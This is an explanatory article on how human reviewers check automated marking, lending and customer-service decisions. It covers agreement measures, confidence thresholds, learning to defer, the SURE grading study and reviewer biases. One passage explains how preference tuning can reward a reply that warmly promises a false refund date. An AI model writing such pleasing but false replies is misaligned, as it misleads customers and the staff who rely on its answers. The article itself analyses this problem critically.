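
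kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one marker gives the low, middle and top marks to 50%, 30% and 20% of essays, and another gives them to 60%, 20% and 20%. If they marked at random in these proportions, they would both choose the low mark 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6), the middle mark 6% and the top mark 4%, so they would agree on 40% of essays by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5, which means they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

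Kappa helps identify models that only appear to mark well. On one of the six questions in Li and colleagues' data, RoBERTa, an older language model, gave the right mark to 79% of the answers but had a kappa of zero. Li and colleagues explain that such a model has usually just guessed the most common mark.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, although confusing a low mark with a top one is worse than confusing neighbouring marks. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the distance between the two marks, so a gap of two counts four times as much as a gap of one. It adds up these penalties, divides by the total expected by chance, and subtracts the result from 1. Here are two invented pairs of markers, each marking 100 essays in the proportions above:

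| | Expected by chance | First pair | Second pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same mark | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| One mark apart | 38 | 26 | 10 |
| Two marks apart | 22 | 4 | 20 |
| Total penalty | 126 | 42 | 90 |
| **Kappa** | 0 | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| **Quadratic weighted kappa** | 0 | **0.67** | **0.29** |

An exam board would much rather employ the first pair, but ordinary kappa cannot tell them apart.

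### When markers share a bias

Neither kind of kappa measures whether the marks are right. Suppose two markers agree on every essay, but both take a mark off for a dialect phrase that the rubric tells them to ignore. Kappa is 1, and no third marker looks at the essays because there is no disagreement to settle. A model trained on their marks will learn to take off the same mark.

Adding markers reduces the effect of one marker's quirks on the score. In one set of essays used in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French language exams, each marker typically contributed half of the score, so a marker who was two marks too harsh would lower it by one mark. In another set, with more markers, each person contributed at most a tenth, so the same harshness would lower the score by at most 0.2. But if every marker is one mark too harsh, the score falls by one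 mark however many there are.

Essay length may be a shared bias of this kind. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between human marks and word counts in a large collection of essays. Longer essays may be better, since students with more to say write more. But a language model's marks for the same essays depended less on length, so either the examiners gave length too much weight or the model gave it too little. Measuring how well the model agrees with the examiners can't show which of these is true.

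The evidence is more direct for students who are still learning English. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) trained models on written science answers, varying how many came from these students. Models trained mostly or entirely on other students' answers reproduced the gap between the two groups' human marks. Adding more answers from English learners narrowed the gap, but the researchers could not tell whether this made the marking fairer or just lowered the other students' marks. They also cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang, in which a system for marking writing showed no bias of its own but repeated the bias in human marking.

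According to the science study, automatic scoring does not amplify existing bias. That is reassuring only if the human marks were fair. If examiners marked English learners half a point too low, a model that reproduced the gap exactly would also mark them half a point too low in every later exam.

Models can also add their own errors. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) trained essay-scoring models that agreed with human marks better than its human baseline did. It still found larger differences than expected between machine and human marks within groups of students, and it names English learners as a concern. High average agreement can hide these differences because a small group has little effect on the average.

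### Letting a model ask about the rubric

Examiners can also improve a model without marking more work, by answering questions about the rubric. GradeHITL, which Li and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, has the model generate these questions. Rubrics often contain specialist terms that experienced markers understand but a model may misinterpret.

The system first marks answers that experts have already marked and explains its reasoning. It then writes questions about the rubric, starting with those about the answers it marked with the least confidence. A human expert answers some of these questions, and another copy of the language model answers the rest. The system discards any question-and-answer pair that does not lead to correct marks on a set of test cases. It uses the remaining pairs to work out why it made mistakes, and adds new rules to the rubric without changing the experts'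 original wording.

The researchers used 80% of the answers to improve the rubrics and the other 20% to test them. GradeOpt, in the table below, is an earlier system that improves the rubric automatically, without any questions. The figures are averages over the six exam questions:

| | Right marks | Kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with the original rubric | 62.2% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
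| GradeOpt | 79.5% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GradeHITL, using questions picked at random | 79.5% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GradeHITL, using questions picked by a trained selector | 82.0% | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting the rubric, which GradeOpt does without asking people questions. The full version of GradeHITL added 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, or roughly one more correct mark per exam question, since each had only about 46 test answers. When the questions put to people were picked at random, accuracy did not improve.

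It is also unclear how much the human expert contributed, because the researchers did not test a version in which the language model answered every question itself. Having an expert explain the rubric still has practical advantages over labelling, because explaining a term once may correct dozens of marks, and other examiners can read the explanation and object to it.

### Teaching a model to answer customers

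The simplest label in customer service is a category. An agent files a message about a broken parcel under "damaged in transit", and a model trained on such labels learns to send similar messages to the same team. If busy agents file everything under the first item on the menu, the model learns to choose that category regardless of what the message says.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to write replies. They show it past conversations with good replies, and adjust it to make the words of each good reply more probable. The model learns to imitate the agents who wrote the replies, including their mistakes. Replies can also go out of date. If a shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, thousands of replies that used to be correct will now train the model to give the wrong answer.

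The next step is often preference tuning. Agents see two replies to the same message and choose the better one, which is quicker than writing a reply. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score *r* that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that an agent prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Developers then tune the main model to write replies that get high scores.

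Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The reward model therefore learns which reply agents preferred, and neither reply has to be right. Suppose one reply apologises warmly and promises the customer a refund within two days, while the other explains stiffly that refunds take ten. An agent who judges by reading will probably prefer the first. She has to check the refund policy to find out that the promise is false.

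At Airbnb, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, had 40 support agents label replies while they dealt with more than 5,000 real cases. Agents compared two drafts, recorded whether they used one and why, rated the documents the system had consulted, and noted any that were missing. The researchers scored each tuned model for helpfulness and for how far the documents it cited matched those a person would cite, with 1 as a perfect match:

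| Training data | Helpfulness | Match of cited documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this tuning | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clear preferences, only where an agent used the reply | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone made replies more helpful but worse at citing the right documents. Keeping only replies that agents had used reversed the decline in citations but lost some of the gain in helpfulness. An agent who sends a reply to a real customer presumably has more reason to check it than one who is only choosing a favourite. Even the best match to the right documents was poor, and citing the right document does not guarantee a correct answer.

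Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect of bad labels by using a language model to remove doubtful examples, including those where an agent's label conflicted with what the agent had told the customer. This removed about a third of the examples for the model that writes replies. The citation score rose from 0.112 to 0.131, while the accuracy of the replies stayed at 0.880. A company that tracked only accuracy would therefore have missed the harm that bad labels did to the model's use of sources.

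Labelling during live work also produced more consistent labels than labelling old cases in spreadsheets. Agreement between agents' preferences and their actual replies rose from 0.635 to 0.832. But consistent labels can still be wrong, because an agent who misunderstands the refund policy can choose the wrong draft and then send the wrong answer. Similarly, two examiners can agree on a grade because they share a bias.

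Agents recorded their preferences about as reliably after the conversation as during it. However, agreement on missing documents fell from 76.5% when agents noted them during the case to 63.9% when they noted them afterwards.

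## How cases are chosen for human review

The model gives each new case an answer and usually a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right. A routing rule then determines whether to accept the answer, refer the case to a reviewer or request more information. Requesting information makes sense when one missing fact could change the answer. If a loan applicant has left out her latest payslip, the software may as well request it before the case reaches an officer, who would need it anyway.

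### Thresholds, fixed rules, requests and chance

A system with a confidence threshold refers an answer to a human reviewer when its confidence in that answer falls below a chosen value. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier marking system that used a threshold to decide which answers to pass to teachers. The system's developers set the threshold using a separate set of answers, to limit errors in the marks that no teacher would see. A threshold directs reviewers to the doubtful cases only if answers with lower confidence are more likely to be wrong.

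Fixed rules select cases for review regardless of the system's confidence. A shop might send every refund request above €200 to an agent, and a bank might send an officer every application that mentions a bereavement or lacks an income figure. Such rules can catch an expensive mistake that the system made with high confidence. But most large refunds are straightforward, so agents review many cases that don't need it, and a dishonest customer who learns the limit can avoid review by claiming €199.

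People who ask for a review of a decision that affects them can supply facts the system lacks, such as the state of a broken parcel. But people rarely complain about mistakes in their favour. Dallas, for example, had little reason to request a rescore of tests it thought were marked too high.

Random selection finds few errors. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, 100 random cases will contain about two errors. Random audits are more useful for measuring how often the system's confident answers are wrong.

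These methods are easy to combine. A bank could apply its fixed rules first, use a threshold for the remaining applications, and still let any applicant ask for an officer to review their case.

### Chow's rule and a loan example

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea of a classifier that can decline to answer to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Chow's rule is to refer a case when the expected cost of the system's best answer is higher than the cost of referring it. If all errors cost the same, this means:

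refer if (1 − confidence) > cost of referral / cost of an error

If an exam board puts the cost of a wrong mark at €20 and pays a marker €2 to read an essay, it should send the marker any essay that the system has more than a 10% chance of marking wrongly. The confidence threshold is therefore 90%.

In lending, wrongly approving a loan and wrongly refusing one have different costs. Suppose a default costs the bank 5,000, a good loan earns it 500 and a review costs 60. For an applicant with default probability *p*, approving the loan has an expected loss of 5,000*p*. Refusing it has an expected loss of 500(1 − *p*), because the bank gives up the profit if the applicant would have repaid. The two losses are equal when *p* is 500/5,500, or about 9.1%, so without review the bank should approve applicants below that threshold and refuse those above it.

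The expected loss is highest at that point, at about 455, and falls on both sides as the right decision becomes clearer.

In its basic form, Chow's rule gives referral a fixed cost and ignores the reviewer's own mistakes. To allow for them, suppose that a review removes 20% of the expected loss. A review that costs 60 is then worthwhile only if the expected loss is above 300. For applicants the bank would otherwise approve, the expected loss is 5,000*p*, which is above 300 when *p* is above 6%. For those it would otherwise refuse, the expected loss is 500(1 − *p*), which is above 300 when *p* is below 40%. The bank should therefore refer everyone with *p* between 6% and 40%.

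If a review removes only 10% of the expected loss, it never pays, because even at the peak it saves about 45 and costs 60. The same calculation for other reviewers gives:

| Share of expected loss removed by review | Default probabilities worth referring |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | None |
| 15% | 8% to 20% |
| 20% | 6% to 40% |
| 30% | 4% to 60% |
| 100% | 1.2% to 88% |

So the right thresholds depend on how good the reviewers are. A bank that assumed its officers were perfect would refer nearly every doubtful applicant to them. If the officers removed only 10% of the loss, the bank would lose money on every review. A bank also can't copy a competitor's thresholds unless the two banks' officers are equally skilled.

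That skill is hard to measure because the bank can see whether applicants repay only if the officer approves them, a problem known as selective labels. The model would also have refused applicants in most of the range from 6% to 40%, and the bank has the least evidence that the predicted probabilities are right for these people.

The example counts only the bank's losses. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant 500, the error costs 1,000 in total, and reviews that remove 20% of the loss become worthwhile up to a default probability of 70%. A lender that ignores this harm will review too few of its refusals.

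### Learning where the reviewer does better

The loan example assumes that reviewers reduce the loss by the same proportion in every kind of case. But a loan officer may be good at reading a self-employed builder's accounts and no better than the model at judging a salaried teacher. In the method called learning to defer, the model is trained on examples of the reviewer's work to pick up these differences.

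In the basic version, the system refers a case if the reviewer is at least as likely as the system to get it right. A system with 70% confidence in its decision should keep the case if reviewers get only 65% of similar cases right, while a system with 90% confidence should refer the case if reviewers would get it right 95% of the time. A confidence threshold of 80% would refer the first case and keep the second.

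Training aims to minimise the errors of the system and the reviewer together:

total errors = the system's errors on the cases it keeps + the reviewer's errors on the cases it refers

Developers cannot easily train a model on this count directly, so they use a substitute. They add "defer" to the model's possible answers. For each example, training raises the score of the correct answer, and also raises the score of "defer" if the reviewer got that example right. In use, the system refers a case to a reviewer when "defer" scores at least as high as every other answer.

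This requires the details of each past case, the correct answer and the reviewer's answer. Exam boards can get all three by having several people mark the same essays. Lenders rarely have all three, because of selective labels and because officers judge only the referred applications. A shop has its agents' replies but would need someone to check whether they were right.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing this form of the problem in 2018. Much of the recent work removes unrealistic assumptions about reviewers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses cases where only a few examples of each reviewer's work are available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows for experts who change over time and adds a small penalty for consulting one.

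Mou and colleagues drop the assumption that a reviewer is equally reliable all day. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks how often the reviewer has recently been right and decides more cases itself when her accuracy falls. In tests with simulated reviewers naming objects in photographs, it raised the joint accuracy of system and reviewer from 90.4% to 93.7% for the reviewer who tired most, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one who tired least. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed 200 real answers from each person, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

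These results don't show that learning to defer would work for loans or essays. Mou and colleagues tested it on photographs, chest X-rays and tweets, mostly with simulated reviewers whose accuracy depended on the time and not on the difficulty of the case. Their system receives a reviewer's results only on cases it refers to her, so if it stops referring cases because she is tired, it has no data to show when she has recovered. The researchers acknowledge that the records the system needs could be used to monitor employees.

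The method can also conflict with the law. If the system keeps a loan refusal instead of sending it to an officer because the officer is tired, the refusal is a solely automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR allows only under certain exceptions.

### SURE: regrading the uncertain answers

Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested a certainty threshold on real coursework. In their method, SURE, a language model marks the same answer 20 times. The most common mark becomes the score, and the share of runs that produced it becomes the certainty. If the certainty is below the threshold, a person reviews the answer. For example, if 13 of the 20 runs give the same mark, the certainty is 65%, so a threshold of 70% would send the answer to a person.

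The coursework came from 46 students on a programming course for psychologists. Its five assignments contained 130 coding exercises and open questions, each marked from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Three small OpenAI models marked the work: gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers also combined the three models' marks by vote. They used the first assignment to choose the threshold of 70% and tested it on the other four.

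The study simulated human regrading using existing marks. Four of the researchers had already marked the answers, although one marked only the first and last assignments. For each uncertain answer, the simulation replaced the machine's mark with one of theirs, picked at random, so a regrade could be wrong. However, the "correct" mark was the one these same researchers gave most often, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

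Korthals and colleagues do not report how much accuracy each reviewed case added, but their grades and marking times can serve as a rough substitute. The table below adds up their results for the four test assignments. A grade is in range if it lies between the lowest and highest grades that the human marks supported. The hours are for one marker, who took 12.5 hours to mark everything by hand.

| | In range before review | In range after review | Hours of review | Grades brought into range per hour |
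| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 9% | 47% | 6.3 | 11 |
| gpt-5-nano | 36% | 67% | 3.6 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54% | 67% | 2.2 | 11 |
| All three together | 46% | 89% | 6.7 | 12 |

The joint vote led to three times as much review as gpt-oss-20b alone, and each hour of review was about as productive. This suggests that a threshold of 70% was too low for gpt-oss-20b and left many wrong marks unreviewed. However, the measure makes human review look better than it is, because the replacement marks came from the people whose grades defined the range.

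Review also removed the largest grading errors. On the Dutch ten-point scale, the joint vote alone graded one student 3.2 points below the human range. After review, no grade was more than 0.4 points outside that range. The reviewed marks for individual answers were right about 93% of the time, compared with 91% to 95% for the human markers.

A stronger model left less for people to do. With OpenAI's larger gpt-5, 36 of the 46 overall course grades were in range without review, and about 52 minutes of review raised this to 40. Pooling gpt-5 with two weaker models and reviewing their disagreements raised it to 44, but this took the same marker 432 minutes, more than six hours longer.

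Korthals and colleagues suggest that models like gpt-5 might make human review of grading unnecessary. Their results offer some support, since none of gpt-5's ten out-of-range grades was off by more than 0.6 points. But the study covered only one course with 46 students, and a small difference can matter to a student near the pass mark.

### Errors the system is sure about

A confidence threshold cannot catch an error that the system makes with high confidence. Korthals and colleagues found that when a mark was wrong, all or nearly all the runs had often agreed on it. Repeated runs show where a model's marks vary, but a model that misinterprets the rubric may give the same wrong mark 20 times in a row.

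One rubric in their course told markers to deduct a point if a student didn't explicitly mention division by zero. An earlier model, gpt-4o, applied this literally, often penalised students who wrote that "you cannot divide by 0", and marked 45% of the answers to that question wrongly. After the researchers reworded the rubric, the newer models got 14% wrong. Some of the improvement may be due to the change of models, but correcting a faulty rubric is clearly better than relying on a threshold to catch every answer the fault affects.

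Pooling different models helps because they are less likely to share a misunderstanding. In SURE, the joint vote separated right marks from wrong ones more clearly than any single model's runs did. However, pooling also sends more answers to review, as the gpt-5 results show. A school could instead refer every answer on which even one run disagrees, but this would still miss mistakes on which all the runs agree. Finding those requires fixed rules, complaints or a random sample.

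### When a language model states its confidence

Marking everything 20 times is expensive, and users cannot see the internal probabilities of many commercial models. The cheapest alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence in each answer. For a threshold to work as intended, the stated confidence has to be calibrated, which means that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

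ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a confidence with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, a right one scores 0.01, and lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says "25%" would average 0.1875.

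Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the one human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation as the Pro model, scored 0.367. A company that switches to a smaller model to save money could therefore make its referral rule unreliable, even if the new model answers most questions well.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found worse overconfidence, with average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy. But one of its models, Gemma-3-4B, is small and was right only 16% of the time, and the best models in ConfidenceBench show that such overconfidence is avoidable.

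*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It found that the models it studied contained well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that this information barely overlapped with the internal signal behind their stated confidence. If the same is true of other models, developers may be able to make stated confidence more accurate without making the models more knowledgeable.

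In grading, some evidence supports asking the model how confident it is. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared ways of estimating confidence on chemistry and science answers, and the models' stated confidence was the best calibrated. But the values from every method bunched near the top of the scale. If nearly every answer gets between 90% and 99%, a threshold of 80% sends almost none to a human. The school has to check the range of values its model produces before choosing a threshold.

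A poorly calibrated model can still refer the right cases for review. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence in each of its right answers and 95% in each of its wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but referring every answer below 97% would catch all the errors. Similarly, a school that wants to review the 50 most doubtful essays only needs scores that rank the essays correctly. Chow's rule does require calibrated scores, because it compares the actual chance of an error with the cost of a review.

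Developers can correct a model's overconfidence by comparing its confidence scores with known results. *CHiL(L)Grader* uses temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number chosen to make its probabilities match its accuracy. On three sets of short answers, the system marked 35% to 65% of the answers automatically and left the rest for people to mark. The automatic marks reached a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80 with the reference marks.

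*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) lets the user choose a level of agreement with people and mathematically guarantees it for the judgements the system keeps. *SCOPE* similarly lets the user set an acceptable error rate when a model picks the better of two answers. Such guarantees generally depend on new cases resembling those used to set the threshold, so a new exam question or refund policy can invalidate them. Agreement with people includes agreement with their shared biases, and an overall guarantee can hold even when the error rate in a small group is much higher.

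### How referral affects groups

Referring cases to human reviewers can reduce errors in every group and still widen the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and its model makes 100 errors in Group A and 160 in Group B. The lender refers the model's low-confidence decisions to loan officers. Because the model was trained mostly on data from people like those in Group A, these decisions include 80 of the 100 errors in Group A but only 40 of the 160 in Group B. If the officers correct half of the errors referred to them and add none, 60 errors remain in Group A and 140 in Group B. The overall error rate falls from 13% to 10%, but the gap grows from 6 percentage points to 8.

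*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found the same pattern in real models. Letting models decline uncertain cases generally improved average accuracy but could widen the differences between groups. This approach worked better when the model was equally accurate for all groups to begin with. The study measured accuracy only on the cases the models kept, so human review of the rest might have narrowed or widened the final gap, depending on how good the reviewers were.

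A model can also misjudge risk differently for different groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. It attributes this to miscalibration, meaning that the same predicted risk corresponded to different real risks in different groups. A rule that refers everyone with a predicted risk above 6% would then begin referring people at a different real risk in each group. According to the audit, adding race and gender to the model would correct the estimates but break US fair lending law.

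Being referred more often can itself be a disadvantage. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider a lender whose officers make every decision with a model's help. If the lender hides the model's uncertain predictions, officers will more often have to decide alone on applicants from groups with little lending history. These applicants will wait longer, and their results will depend more on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, unless the lender can show that the practice is a proportionate way to reduce errors.

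Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer every prediction and put a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. This keeps all applicants in the same process and gives the officer more information. But an officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse, which would harm the applicants it was meant to protect. Sargeant and colleagues make a legal argument about a hypothetical lender, and they say it is uncertain whether flags improve decisions.

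Other remedies change the referral rule. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust an existing model to meet chosen limits on both referrals and differences between groups. Their method does not need the outcomes of past cases, which helps a lender with selective labels. Sargeant and colleagues also mention recalibrating the model and setting a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds would treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group, so a US lender would probably face the same legal obstacle as with adding race to the model.

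There is little evidence on which students are referred for human review in marking. Korthals and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in which students SURE referred, but they did not test for one formally. They cite one study of short answers that found no bias and one of job applications that found bias by gender and race.

### When referrals outnumber reviewers

A threshold determines which cases go to people, but the number of cases can vary. Suppose a bank receives 2,000 applications a day and refers 10% of them to officers who can each review 25 a day. Eight officers can handle that load. If a downturn pushes 15% of applicants into the referral range, 300 cases arrive each day and 100 of them go unreviewed. After ten working days, 1,000 applicants are waiting, and the eight officers would need a working week to clear the backlog if they reviewed nothing else.

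SURE shows that the workload can vary widely even when the threshold stays the same. With the joint vote, the marker in the table had to spend 45% of the full marking time on the second assignment and 71% on the fourth. A school that had staffed for the second assignment would have had too few markers for the fourth.

One remedy is to refer a fixed number of cases, starting with the least certain. Korthals and colleagues suggest this for teachers, who can then decide in advance how much time to spend. But on a day with many difficult cases, the system will decide some that it would normally refer. If it refused a loan this way, the bank would be making a solely automated decision because its officers were busy.

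A lender can also include delay in the cost of a review. If waiting raises that cost from 60 to 80 in the loan example, an officer who removes 20% of the expected loss should see only applicants with a default risk between 8% and 20%, instead of between 6% and 40%. Each referral also lengthens the wait for the next applicant, so the right range changes during the day and the rule becomes harder to manage. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem of congested experts.

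Long queues can also make reviews worse because officers hurry. If they remove 10% of the expected loss instead of 20%, every referral in the example costs more than it saves, even at the original cost of 60. Hiring another officer may then be worth more than any change to the threshold.

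## How reviewers use the system's answer

A reviewer usually sees the system's answer before she gives her own. How she uses that answer determines whether her review removes more errors than it adds.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and gets a share *e* of them wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *h* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. The errors that remain are the ones she missed plus the ones she added:

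final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones, the final error rate is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.03, or 5.85%. This is slightly worse than the system alone. Because the system's right answers outnumber its errors by 19 to 1, the reviewer introduces errors in 2.85% of cases and corrects them in only 2%.

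Review reduces errors only if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. With a system that is wrong 1% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. Here is the same reviewer working on 10,000 cases from five different systems:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
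| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 294 | 414 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |

Her work stops helping once the system's error rate falls below about 7%. In practice, *h* and *f* would change as the system improved. A reviewer who learns that the system is rarely wrong will probably override it less, which lowers both. The errors that a better system still makes may also be harder to spot, which would lower only *h*.

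Review is easier to justify when only the doubtful cases are referred. Suppose the system makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and 300 of them are among the 1,000 answers in which it has least confidence. Suppose also that a reviewer corrects 40% of the errors she sees and changes 3% of the right answers to wrong ones. If she reviews only those 1,000 answers, she corrects 120 errors and adds 21, so the total falls to 401. If she reviews all 10,000, she corrects 200 errors but adds 285, so the total rises to 585.

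In that case she would override 485 decisions, and 285 of those overrides would be mistakes. A manager could not tell this from the number of overrides, and would need cases with known answers to measure *h* and *f*.

The formula also gives every error the same weight. In the earlier loan example, a default cost the bank 5,000 and a good loan earned it 500. If an officer saved ten good applicants from wrongful refusal, the bank would earn 5,000, but it would lose all of that if the officer also approved one borrower who defaulted.

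### Applying the formula to two groups

The formula can also be written as *f* + *e*(1 − *h* − *f*). If a reviewer is equally good at judging two groups, the gap between their error rates therefore shrinks to (1 − *h* − *f*) times its original size. For the reviewer above, that is 57%. But she may be worse at judging one of the groups:

| | System alone | Reviewer equally good in both groups | Reviewer worse in Group B |
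| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in Group A | 4.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Errors in Group B | 10.0% | 8.7% | 13.4% |
| **Error-rate gap** | **6.0 points** | **3.4 points** | **8.1 points** |

When the reviewer is equally good in both groups, the gap narrows partly because her changes make the decisions about Group A worse. A lender that announced only the narrower gap would hide this. In the last column, she corrects only 20% of the errors in Group B and changes 6% of the right answers to wrong ones, perhaps because she knows less about the kinds of work people in that group do.

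If most of a reviewer's mistaken overrides turn refusals into approvals in Group A and approvals into refusals in Group B, the gap between the groups' approval rates may grow even as their error rates become more equal.

### Why reviewers accept or override an answer

**Automation bias** lowers both *h* and *f*, because a reviewer who accepts answers without checking them rarely corrects a wrong one or spoils a right one. If she accepts everything, the error rate stays at *e*, so decisions are no worse than the system's own. But the bank is paying for checks she doesn't make, and applicants may trust those checks. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If that is common, reviewers miss the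 errors that matter most.

**Anchoring** means starting from a number already seen and adjusting it too little. An examiner who would have given an essay 3 out of 6 might give it 4 after seeing the machine's 5. Lowering the mark from 5 to 4 looks like independent judgement, but 4 is still too high.

**Distrust after visible errors** has the opposite effect. In 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed the human alternative. A customer service agent who saw a made-up delivery date in one of the software's replies last week may rewrite its correct replies today, which raises *f*.

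Prejudice affects which answers a reviewer checks. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which police officers followed an algorithm's advice when it matched their own intuition. A loan officer who thinks young men are reckless might accept every refusal of a young man and look closely at the others. She then has a lower *h* for young men, even if she never overrides an answer out of prejudice.

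Time pressure makes it harder to find evidence against the system's answer. A loan officer with two minutes can reread the form but cannot phone the applicant's employer. Laboratory experiments have also found that people in a hurry anchor on the score they see.

Fear of blame discourages reviewers from making overrides that could later look bad. A loan officer may have to answer for a borrower who defaults, but nobody finds out about a wrongful refusal. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, perhaps because they think someone else is responsible.

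The best reason to expect a reviewer to correct far more decisions than she spoils is that she has information the system lacks. If she has only the information the model used, she can improve on its decisions only by interpreting the same facts better than a model fitted to thousands of cases. If she also knows that the applicant's employer has just closed, she can correct an error that no analysis of the form would reveal. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, which estimated that advisers plausibly used context unavailable to the algorithm in about two-thirds of their interventions.

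### The Joint Research Centre's lending and hiring experiment

Gaudeul and colleagues ran the Joint Research Centre experiment to find out whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They first collected real behaviour to predict. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. As a stand-in for performance at work, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also said how much they would repay if a banker lent them 100 points and they turned these into 300, all of which they were free to keep.

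The researchers then trained two kinds of model on these results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

That summer, 1,411 banking and human resources (HR) professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. They earned more if the people they chose repaid more or solved more sums. The researchers told those with an AI whether it took account of gender and nationality, and the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. For example, a banker with the generic AI could see a minus sign next to "Female".

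The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time. Since they were choosing between two people, they would have matched about half the recommendations by choosing at random. Statistical analysis confirmed that better grades influenced their choices, but the fair AI's grades had no more influence than the generic AI's. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in an earlier summary that the professionals had "largely ignored" the advice, but the final report's figures are more consistent with a weak influence than with none.

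Having an AI did not help them choose better applicants:

| | Bankers: average points repaid | HR staff: average sums solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| With the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| With the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| If they had always followed the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| If they had always followed the generic AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did about as well as chance. The review formula helps explain why the AI made so little difference. Suppose an AI identifies the better applicant in 80% of pairs and a banker follows it 55% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Then *h* and *f* are both 45%, and the banker picks the worse applicant in 47% of pairs, compared with 20% if the banker always followed the AI.

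The table probably overstates how good the AI was, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 528 applicants. Unlike real loan officers, the professionals saw only the facts that the AI used, so they could not correct it with information it lacked.

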